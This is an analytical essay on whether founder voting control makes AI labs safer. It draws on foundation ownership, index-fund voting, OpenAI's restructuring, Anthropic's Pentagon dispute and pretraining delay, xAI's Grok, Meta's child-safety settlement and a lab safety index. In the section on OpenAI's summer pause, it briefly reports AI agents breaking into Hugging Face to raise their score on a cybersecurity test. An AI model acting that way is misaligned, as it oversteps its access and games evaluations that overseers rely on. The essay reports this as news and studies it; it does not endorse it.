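In Denmark, foundations have preserved some companies' missions for generations after the founder's death. J.C. Jacobsen, who started the brewer Carlsberg, set up a foundation in 1876 to support science and left it his brewery. The Carlsberg Foundation now owns about 30% of the company and holds about three-quarters of the votes. The Royal Danish Academy of Sciences and Letters elects the foundation's board, so its directors don't simply choose their own successors. The Novo Nordisk Foundation has 28% of the shares and 77% of the votes in the drugmaker Novo Nordisk.

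Outside investors own most of both companies but can't outvote the foundation. In *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (2018), Steen Thomsen, an economist at Copenhagen Business School, and his co-authors Poulsen, Børsting and Kuhn found that Danish companies owned by foundations survive longer, replace their managers less often and borrow less than other companies. An earlier study by Thomsen and Caspar Rose found that listed foundation-owned companies performed no worse financially than their peers. Founders may be more likely to leave strong companies to foundations, so foundation ownership may not fully explain these results.

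Research on these companies also suggests that they do better if the foundation's directors stay separate from the company's managers but think of themselves as the company's owners. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* expressed doubt that Anthropic's trustees would come to think this way, given their one-year terms and two early departures.

The Danish record shows that a mission can survive without a founder, but Fried and Reiter explain why this is harder for an AI lab. The Novo Nordisk Foundation pays for medical research out of Novo Nordisk's profits, so it wants higher profits, as other shareholders do. In 2025, when the company was losing ground to Eli Lilly in weight-loss drugs, the foundation forced out the chairman and the other independent directors because it wanted faster change. An owner with a safety mission, by contrast, would sometimes have to ask its company to earn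 less.

Fried and Reiter know of only three companies that have combined profit-seeking investors with guardians whose mission conflicts sharply with profit: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. That is too few to estimate how often such a structure fails.

### How index funds vote

Index funds buy shares in every company in a stock market index, so they would own part of almost any large listed lab. They rarely campaign against managers. *The Specter of the Giant Three* (Bebchuk and Hirst, 2019) estimated that BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street together cast about a quarter of the votes at the average large American company. BlackRock has reported voting with management on close to nine in ten proposals. *Do Index Funds Monitor?* (Heath, Macciocchi, Michaely and Ringgenberg, 2022) found that index funds were more likely than actively managed funds to side with management on contentious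 governance questions.

Index funds' voting habits could protect a founder who has lost a majority. Suppose a founder who runs a lab has 40% of the votes and index funds have a fifth of the rest, or 12% of the total. If the funds vote with management, the founder's side has 52%. Votes that a founder sells to an index fund therefore won't necessarily be cast against the founder, at least while the company is doing well.

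The funds would be much less help to someone who wanted to make a lab more careful. BlackRock supported 47% of environmental and social shareholder proposals in the year to June 2021, but only about 4% (20 of 493) in the year to June 2024. Vanguard supported none of the 400 it considered in the 2024 American voting season. Both argued that many proposals were too prescriptive or asked for things companies already did. They were also under political pressure, and several Republican-led states had withdrawn money from BlackRock.

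A lower rate of support doesn't prove that the funds care less about harm, because the proposals changed. Other shareholders have sometimes been more willing to act, as Meta's outside investors were on child safety. But nothing in this voting record suggests that index funds would stop a lab's managers from releasing a risky model. Opponents of the tax are right that such owners wouldn't protect the mission, though the funds would be more likely to leave a careful founder alone than to overrule one.

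### OpenAI's investors and staff

The people who reversed OpenAI's dismissal of Sam Altman in November 2023 had no votes. The non-profit's board controlled the business, and Microsoft, which owned 49% of the for-profit company, had no seat on that board. OpenAI had warned investors in writing to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation".

Microsoft learned of the dismissal only moments before it happened. Fried and Reiter report that it publicly promised to work with the new leadership while privately pressing for Altman's return, and that other investors led by Thrive Capital also campaigned to bring him back. When the board appointed another interim chief executive two days later, Microsoft announced that it would hire Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman. It also assured OpenAI's employees that it had jobs for them.

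Microsoft's offer made it much easier for nearly all the employees to sign a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Ilya Sutskever, a director who had helped remove Altman, signed it too. Employees also had money at stake, because outside investors were pulling out of a planned purchase of their shares and considering valuing them at zero, according to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*. After Altman returned, the purchase went ahead at a valuation of $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before.

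Money may not have been the employees' main reason for backing Altman. The board never gave them a full explanation, and many of them probably trusted him more than directors they hardly knew. Whatever their motives, the crisis doesn't fit the objection to the tax well, because investors and staff used their power to keep a co-founder in charge, against directors who were apparently worried at least partly about safety.

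#### What the restructuring changed

Investors got more of what they wanted two years later, again without outvoting anyone. The Japanese investor SoftBank made new funding conditional on OpenAI removing the limit on investors' profits. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed removing the limit and making the non-profit a shareholder without control. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise the non-profit, did not accept its loss of control, and OpenAI dropped that part of the plan in May 2025. The final arrangement took effect in October.

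| | Before October 2025 | Since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Control of the for-profit company | The non-profit's directors ran it directly | The non-profit, now the OpenAI Foundation, appoints every director |
| Investors' profits | Capped, at up to 100 times the investment | No cap |
| The non-profit's claim on profits | Everything above the caps | A 26% stake, with a right to more shares if the valuation passes a set level |
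| Directors' duties | The mission | The mission alone on safety and security; otherwise a balance with other interests |
| Investors' power over directors | None | Holders of two-thirds of the other shares can remove up to a third of the directors in a year |

The investors' new right to remove directors is weak, because the Foundation can choose the replacements. The Foundation can also veto changes to the company's public purpose and some large transactions. On paper, the non-profit kept control but gave up much of its claim on very large profits. The clause requiring directors to ignore shareholders on safety and security was stricter than anything in Anthropic's charter when Fried and Reiter compared the two companies.

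Public officials were able to protect the non-profit's control only because OpenAI had begun as a charity. Fried and Reiter doubt that the attorneys general will always have the will, staff or political strength to enforce the mission. They also think OpenAI's current directors are less likely than their predecessors to confront investors, partly because engineers could take any abandoned project to a rival.

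### Why weakening shareholders may not be enough

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* blamed staff and suppliers, more than ordinary shareholders, for the drift it predicted at OpenAI and Anthropic. A young lab can't pay them enough in cash, so it pays staff partly in shares and accepts investment from suppliers partly as computing credit. Both groups then want growth as much as any investor does. Unlike ordinary investors, they can cripple the lab by leaving or cutting off its computing power.

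Shares change how much risk an employee will accept. Suppose a release has an even chance of quadrupling a lab's value or destroying it. An employee who has only a salary gains little if it succeeds and may lose their job if it fails. An employee with $5 million in shares has an even chance of ending up with $20 million or nothing, an average of $10 million. Engineers who can easily find another job have even less to fear from failure.

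According to the chapter, Anthropic's trust has a similar weakness. The large shareholders who can enforce the trust's agreement are much more likely to sue trustees who cost the company money than those who let it take profitable risks.

The chapter discussed paying staff more shares if the lab avoids accidents and meets safety goals. But someone would have to measure safety, and such awards usually pay out after about three years, while some dangers may take much longer to appear. A lab could instead raise cash for salaries by selling bonds that it needn't repay if it meets its social goals, or low-interest debt that turns into shares if it abandons them. According to the chapter, too few investors would probably buy these securities.

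The chapter's theory rests partly on acknowledged speculation about what happened inside OpenAI, and partly on the assumption that people with valuable shares will usually put money first. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in 2026 gives some reason to doubt that assumption.

### Anthropic's investors and the Pentagon

The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. A day before the deadline in late February, Amodei said the company could not "in good conscience accede" (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026, *Anthropic refuses to bend to Pentagon on AI safeguards*). President Trump then ordered government agencies to stop using Anthropic's products within six months. The Pentagon moved to designate the company a supply-chain risk, which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said would force military contractors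 to stop using Anthropic's technology in any part of their business.

Axios' *Anthropic vs. White House puts $60 billion at risk* (2026) reported that over 200 investors had put more than $60 billion into Anthropic, half of it in the previous month. Some pressed for a settlement. Reuters' *Big tech group supports Anthropic in Pentagon fight* (2026) reported that Amodei discussed the dispute with Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, and that the venture capital firms Lightspeed and Iconiq contacted Anthropic's executives. Other investors approached people they knew in the administration. Some investors were frustrated that Amodei had antagonized officials, and one person briefed on the matter called it "an ego and diplomacy problem".

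The investors also told Anthropic's executives that they still supported the company. Reuters reported that they wanted to find a solution, and did not describe any threat to withhold money or remove Amodei. *Anthropic's investors don't have its back in its fight with the Pentagon* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that the biggest backers stayed silent in public. Fortune (2026) spoke to six investors and found them divided. One said he respected Anthropic's position but warned that America's adversaries were developing the same capabilities with far fewer constraints. Another disagreed with the company, though many investors backed it.

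Anthropic kept its restrictions and went to court. In August, a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech, but in September an appeals court voted two to one to uphold another, made under a different law. That ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. Investors who had feared for their money still gained, as Anthropic's valuation rose from $380 billion in February to $1.5 trillion when it went public.

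During Anthropic's dispute with the government, its founders had no special voting shares and each owned less than 2% of the company. They still resisted, even though the government could hurt the company's sales and nervous investors urged them to calm things down. Anyone who thinks a lab's principles depend on its founders' voting control has to explain why Anthropic's principles survived without it.

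One explanation is that the principles were also good for business. Some investors told Reuters that Amodei couldn't give in without alienating employees and the customers who had come to Anthropic because of his stance. Claude had just become the most downloaded free app in Apple's store. The staff were a reason to hold firm in this case, although *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* predicted that they would pull a lab towards profit. Investors might have pushed much harder if the restrictions had driven away customers and engineers.

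### Pressure without a majority

These conflicts became well known because something went wrong. Shareholders who accept lower profits for the sake of a mission don't make the news, so a list of famous fights exaggerates how often investors attack a company's mission. Thomsen and his colleagues avoided this problem by studying large groups of companies, including ones that had no crisis, but those companies' missions rarely required them to give up profit. A better study would follow every company that adopted a costly public goal, starting before anyone knew the outcome.

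The funds that pressed for change at Etsy and Danone owned a few per cent of the shares, and succeeded because the boards gave in. A founder with a majority could have refused, since the funds' main threat was to win over other shareholders. If a wealth tax left a founder without a majority, the founder would lose this protection against such campaigns.

A voting majority would have been much less useful against SoftBank, which could refuse to invest, or against Microsoft, which could hire the staff. AI labs are especially exposed to such pressure while they need billions of dollars for computing power and compete for a small number of researchers. If a lab became profitable enough to pay for its own growth, investors would have less leverage and the founders' votes would matter more.

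## Whether founder-controlled labs have acted more safely

A founder's votes protect a lab's safety work only if the founder uses them for that. Opponents of the tax assume that founders do, and that whoever replaced them would not. The best test is how founders have behaved when caution meant giving something up, but most accounts of such moments come from the labs themselves, which benefit from a reputation for caution. In November 2026 Amodei wrote that many people had joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks new recruits to give their reason to the companies they turned down. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes the passage and worries that applicants may cite whatever they think Anthropic wants to hear.

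Anthropic's founders also ran the company for more than five years before it went public and introduced the Class F share. Most of their record therefore shows how they behave as managers and is little evidence of what a guaranteed majority of the general vote adds.

### Costly restraint at Anthropic

In spring 2022 Anthropic finished training the first version of Claude and, by its own later account, used it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and had about 100 million users within a few months. By the time Claude came out in March 2023, Anthropic had probably lost its best chance of leading the consumer market.

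In 2022, though, hardly anyone knew how popular a chatbot would be, so the founders gave up less than it now appears. Other companies held models back too. Google, under a hired chief executive, kept its LaMDA chatbot from the general public for well over a year, and OpenAI spent about six months testing GPT-4 before releasing it.

Anthropic made a more deliberate sacrifice when it restricted the release of Mythos Preview in 2026, because by then it knew what such a model could earn. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), the model found thousands of unknown security flaws across nearly every major operating system and browser, and wrote working attacks for them, in some cases for under $50 a run. Those findings came from Anthropic's own researchers, but the US government also took the danger seriously. In June, Anthropic publicly released Fable 5, a successor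 with more safeguards, and within days the Commerce Department ordered it suspended, citing national security. The department later imposed similar restrictions on an OpenAI model.

The suspension supports Anthropic's decision to restrict Mythos Preview, but it also means officials thought the company had released the next model too freely. The government was in a bitter dispute with Anthropic at the time, so its judgment may not have been neutral.

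#### The delay of November 2026

On November 30, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next frontier model, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reported that the delay would last at least six weeks and that Anthropic was moving more than 100 technical staff from improving its models to safety-related work. In a passage posted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

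The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, thought the delay would change much less. Its median estimate, reported by Lifland (2026) in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, was that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only 2 to 3 days, though Lifland thought this slightly too low. The effect is small largely because research continues during the delay, and the training run can use what researchers learn in that time.

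Anthropic also said it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research that makes later models more capable. The group expected this to matter more. If Anthropic kept to the rule throughout the period when AI takes over AI research, it would delay full automation of that research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Amodei wanted the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

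These forecasts cover only when capabilities arrive. Amodei said the delay was mainly meant to protect the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it, and to improve its alignment. In six weeks, 100 people do nearly twelve person-years of work. That work could make the model considerably safer even if it arrived almost on schedule, though nobody outside the company can yet tell whether it did.

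Investors didn't punish the delay. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, relayed a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading after news of the delay, which would add some $130 billion to the company's value. Investors may have expected the delay to cost the company little, or other news may have moved the price. Either way, it is hard to argue that the founders needed 50.1% of the vote to protect this decision from angry shareholders.

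OpenAI paused model training for a while that summer, although no founder controls it through votes. In July its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while trying to raise their score on a cybersecurity test. Altman said the breach forced the pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Anthropic says it acted before an accident, which is better than reacting to one as OpenAI did. But Anthropic had also announced temporary changes of pace around the start of September, and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a non-profit on AI standards, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed predictable, verifiable pacing instead of "ad hoc decisions to slow down".

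### Where Anthropic gave way

In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models' capabilities. The third version of its safety policy, published in February 2026, weakened that promise. Jared Kaplan, one of the seven founders, told TIME that it wouldn't help anyone for Anthropic to stop while competitors went ahead, a position that a profit-seeking shareholder would also have supported.

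OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta also weakened or dropped commitments to pause, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). A non-profit controls OpenAI, a listed parent owns Google DeepMind, and a single founder controls Meta. Competition is a simpler explanation for the four similar retreats than voting control.

Anthropic has been open about its reluctance to slow down alone. In June 2026 it suggested a worldwide mechanism for slowing or pausing AI development, on the condition that the other leading labs took part and could prove they had slowed. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he didn't think this was a genuine call to slow down (*Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*). Mowshowitz thought Anthropic's October prospectus took the same position as the June proposal.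 As he read it, the company would let outside evaluators work inside it, but anything further had to apply across the industry. He also thought the prospectus played down both the danger of AI and the company's willingness to pay for safety.

The November delay went further than the prospectus, since no rival had agreed to wait, but it was far smaller than the pause Anthropic once promised.

In September Amodei wrote that he and his colleagues "have tried to prioritize caution over speed and prudence over profit" (Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*). David Karpf, a political communication scholar, replied that Amodei was very concerned about AI's dangers, but not enough to delay the flotation (Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*). Anthropic had about $131 billion on hand, by Mowshowitz's count, so it could have waited. But it had committed to spending roughly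 $800 billion on computing power, and it could hardly do that without new money or very fast growth. A lab with those commitments has strong reasons not to slow down, whoever controls it.

#### Gulf money and military work

Anthropic's founders had already changed their minds about investors because they needed capital. In 2024 the company reportedly ruled out Saudi money on national security grounds. In July 2025 WIRED published a memo in which Amodei told staff that Anthropic would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. He admitted that this would probably enrich dictators, but argued that the company would struggle to stay at the frontier without the region's capital. He hoped to accept it without giving those governments any power over Anthropic. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund invested that September, and MGX, an Abu Dhabi state-backed fund, invested in February 2026.

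Opponents of the tax fear that forced sales would bring in foreign owners of this kind. Anthropic's founders invited them in without a tax, and for the same reason a purely commercial owner would have given. The decision shows that the founders dropped a scruple when it became expensive, but not that they would sell the company to anyone, because small stakes without control are much less dangerous than a takeover.

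Outside reviewers have also criticized Anthropic's military work, even though the company refuses to allow fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. The Future of Life Institute's panel objected to "questionable military engagements", including a reported link to an American strike on a school in Minab, Iran. When Amodei was asked about a strike that reportedly killed around 120 children, he conceded he didn't know how the military had used Claude. He said the use did not cross the company's red lines because a human had made the final decision.

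### Musk and Grok

Musk once seemed to be the kind of founder the objection is about. He helped start OpenAI because he feared unsafe AI. In March 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and he set up xAI the same month.

In July 2025 xAI told its chatbot, Grok, not to avoid politically incorrect claims. Grok soon praised Hitler on X, Musk's social network, and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologized and removed the instruction. Within about a week, the Pentagon announced a contract with the company worth up to $200 million.

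Around the start of 2026, people used Grok to edit photographs of women and children to make them appear undressed. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about three million sexualized images in 11 days, some 23,000 of them apparently showing children. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked the chatbot, and British and European regulators opened investigations. xAI first limited image generation to paying users on X, then added stricter controls. CNN reported that Musk had internally resisted restrictions on Grok and that several safety staff had recently left.

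Neither episode was the kind of catastrophe that worries Davidson and colleagues, but both involved skipping easy precautions that most other large developers already took. A founder who skips those seems unlikely to accept more demanding ones. Outside shareholders could not have overruled Musk, and they may not have wanted to, since investors continued to value his company very highly.

### Meta's shareholders and child safety

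We know more about what Meta's outside shareholders wanted, because they voted. In August 2026 the company agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle claims that it had designed Facebook and Instagram to be addictive to children (Associated Press' *Meta reaches $18B settlement with states over teen social media addiction* (2026)). News From The States' *Meta to pay 47 states up to $17.1B* (2026) put the figure for the states and territories at up to $17.1 billion. Meta admitted no wrongdoing, but agreed to limit teenagers to two hours a day and block their access overnight.

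In *Shareholders Warned Meta's Board About Child Safety Seven Years Ago* (2026), the campaign group As You Sow blames Zuckerberg's extra votes, and its chief executive says he overrode even majorities of the independent shareholders. The group's main example, a proposal for a report on hate speech, disinformation and incitement, won 63.1% of the independent vote but only 19% in the official count. However, the proposal did not deal specifically with children.

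Votes on child safety itself are better evidence. PRI, a network of investors that signed up to principles for responsible investment, records in *Child Safety Online at Meta* that 18.46% of votes supported a proposal for Meta to set targets and publish yearly figures on harm to children. A similar proposal won 16.28%, according to PRI's *Report on child safety impacts and actual harm reduction at Meta*. If Zuckerberg cast about the same proportion of votes at those meetings as in 2026, a little over two-thirds, the proposals won roughly 59% and 52% of the other shareholders' votes. IPJC (2026), a faith-based group that campaigns on Meta's pay policy, likewise claims that such proposals had won up to 60% of the independent vote.

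Outside shareholders were much less keen to change how Meta pays its executives. In 2026 campaigners asked the board to study linking pay to child safety, citing jury verdicts against Meta that March and more than 2,400 other lawsuits (ICCR 2026). The proposal won 3.4% of the vote. The newsletter *Meta AGM Results* calculated that it would have won only 11.1% without Zuckerberg's shares. By the same method, a proposal on ending his extra votes would have won 85.2%.

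The other shareholders evidently supported asking Meta for information more than changing its managers' pay, and supported equal voting rights for themselves far more than either. Shareholder proposals like these are usually advisory, so Meta's board could have ignored them even if a majority had voted for them. Directors who do that at an ordinary company risk losing their seats, but Meta's directors needed only Zuckerberg's support to keep theirs.

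Zuckerberg also made some of the decisions himself. According to a complaint by Massachusetts, he rejected his staff's proposal to ban Instagram filters that imitate cosmetic surgery, saying that people wanted them. He owns under 14% of the shares, so he bears about $2.4 billion of an $18 billion settlement, and the shareholders he outvoted bear the rest. The yearly payments are less than 1% of Meta's 2025 revenue, according to Fortune (2026), so they may not do much to deter even the company as a whole.

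The settlement concerns social media, and a founder could be careless about teenagers' phone use but careful with advanced AI. Still, this is a rare case in which outside investors voted, apparently by a majority, for more attention to a harm and the founder outvoted them.

### How outside reviewers rate the labs

The latest AI Safety Index, published in July 2026, compares nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains, such as risk assessment, current harms and governance. Staff at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, gathered public evidence up to June 3 and sent each company a survey. Seven outside experts then graded the companies on an absolute scale, each covering the domains they knew. The institute averaged the grades within each domain and then across domains, giving each company a score from 0 (F) to 4 (A).

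The table sets those scores beside who controlled each company when the evidence was gathered, and adds events from later in 2026.

| Company | Control in June 2026 | Grade and score | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Trust meant to choose most directors; no Class F share yet | C+ (2.66) | Restricted Mythos Preview; delayed pretraining | Weakened its pledge to pause |
| OpenAI | Non-profit foundation | C (2.28) | Strongest on risk assessment; paused training after a breach | Leaders can override its safety advisers |
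| Google DeepMind | Alphabet, where two founders have just over half the votes | C (2.01) | Broadened its safety framework | Unclear who could stop a release against executives' wishes |
| Meta | Zuckerberg | D+ (1.32) | More detailed safety framework | Child-safety settlement |
| xAI | Musk | F (0.65) | No progress that the index highlighted | No evidence of a meaningful safety team |

xAI had been fourth in the previous edition, according to Fortune (2025), and dropped to seventh. Mistral, the lab that French opponents of the tax most want to protect, came last with 0.33. The reviewers wrote that its leaders consistently play down the risks of the most advanced AI. Even the best companies managed only a D+ for existential safety, meaning their preparation for AI that could match or exceed people and escape their control.

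The index relies mostly on what companies disclose, so a careful but secretive lab would score badly, and the institute can't check whether the disclosures are true. Only five of the nine companies answered the survey. One of the institute's co-founders, Jaan Tallinn, led an early investment round in Anthropic, and Musk once gave the institute $10 million. But the experts were chosen for having no conflicts of interest, and their grades don't appear to favour Musk.

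Using the index to judge founder control is also somewhat circular, because governance counts toward a company's grade in one domain. Anthropic earned a B in that domain, its second-best grade. Leaving it out reduces Anthropic's lead over OpenAI by about a quarter, judging by the published letter grades, but doesn't change the order of the five companies in the table.

### Why five labs can't settle it

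The scores seem to contradict the objection, since the two companies without a founder majority came first and second, but a random ranking of the five companies would put those two on top one time in ten. Whether Google DeepMind counts as founder-controlled is also debatable. Page and Brin founded its parent, but its own founders gave up ownership when they sold it to Google in 2014 and later failed to negotiate more independence.

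The companies differ in much more than who controls them. Anthropic sells mostly to businesses, which don't want a model that embarrasses them or leaks their data, so caution helps its sales. Meta earns its money from advertising, so it gains when people spend longer on its apps. xAI shares an owner with a social network where provocation attracts attention. The attorneys general who made OpenAI's non-profit keep control also have no such power over Meta or xAI.

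Founders also choose how their labs are governed. Founders who worry about AI may be more likely to set up a trust, and those who dislike interference may be more likely to demand shares with ten votes each. If so, both the structure and the safety record come from the founder's character, and changing the structure alone might not change the safety record.

A better test would compare the same lab before and after a change of control that had nothing to do with safety. Anthropic's flotation comes close because it gave the same seven people many more votes, but they have held those votes for only a few weeks. The flotation also brought in public shareholders, so any change in the company's behaviour could be due to the extra votes or to the new shareholders.

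### Founders in general and these founders in particular

Someone can reasonably trust Amodei with Anthropic and not want Musk to control xAI, but that judgment about two people doesn't support founder control in general. A wealth tax would apply to both of them, and it would take votes from Musk and Zuckerberg sooner than from Anthropic's founders. It would therefore weaken founder control least at the lab with the best current rating.

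Founder control makes a lab's safety depend heavily on the values of one or a few people. In Hart and Zingales's model, a lab holds back a dangerous release if the people deciding give enough weight, λ, to the damage. Suppose λ is 0.9 for half of all founders and 0.1 for the other half, while outside shareholders would vote as if theirs were 0.5. The table shows the proportion of labs that would hold back an AI model that does $60 of damage per share.

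| Extra profit from release | λ needed to hold back | Labs run by founders | Labs run by outside shareholders |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 a share | 0.83 | Half | None |
| $24 a share | 0.40 | Half | All |

Founders act more safely than outside shareholders when caution requires a large sacrifice, because only unusually careful people will make it. When the sacrifice is small, outside shareholders act more safely because no single reckless person can refuse to make it. The numbers are invented, but xAI skipped precautions that required little sacrifice, which fits the second row.

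If a single reckless release is enough to cause a catastrophe, founder control looks worse. In the first row, half the founders release the model anyway, so the careful half may achieve little beyond avoiding direct responsibility. In the second row, founder control causes a disaster that outside shareholders would have prevented. The careful founders can still help if they lead the field and use that lead to persuade governments or rivals to slow down, which is roughly Amodei's strategy.

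#### When the founders leave

Trusting a lab because of particular founders also stops making sense once they leave or die. xAI had twelve founders in 2023, and at least half had left by February 2026, but Musk's control didn't weaken. Meta's 2012 IPO filing warned investors that if Zuckerberg still controlled the company when he died, control might pass to a successor he had chosen. An investor or regulator who trusts Zuckerberg has no particular reason to trust that successor.

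Anthropic's arrangement depends less on any one person. The Class F share needs at least three of the seven founders to continue. If each founder independently has a 5% chance of leaving each year, and named successors don't count, the chance that at least three remain is about 90% after ten years and 49% after twenty. If successors do count, the share could last much longer.

Opponents of a wealth tax who expect the most dangerous years to come soon can answer that today's founders will probably still be in charge. They then have to defend the specific people now running each lab, including Musk, rather than founders in general. Opponents who expect the danger to last for decades have to defend the founders' successors, whose names are confidential at Anthropic.
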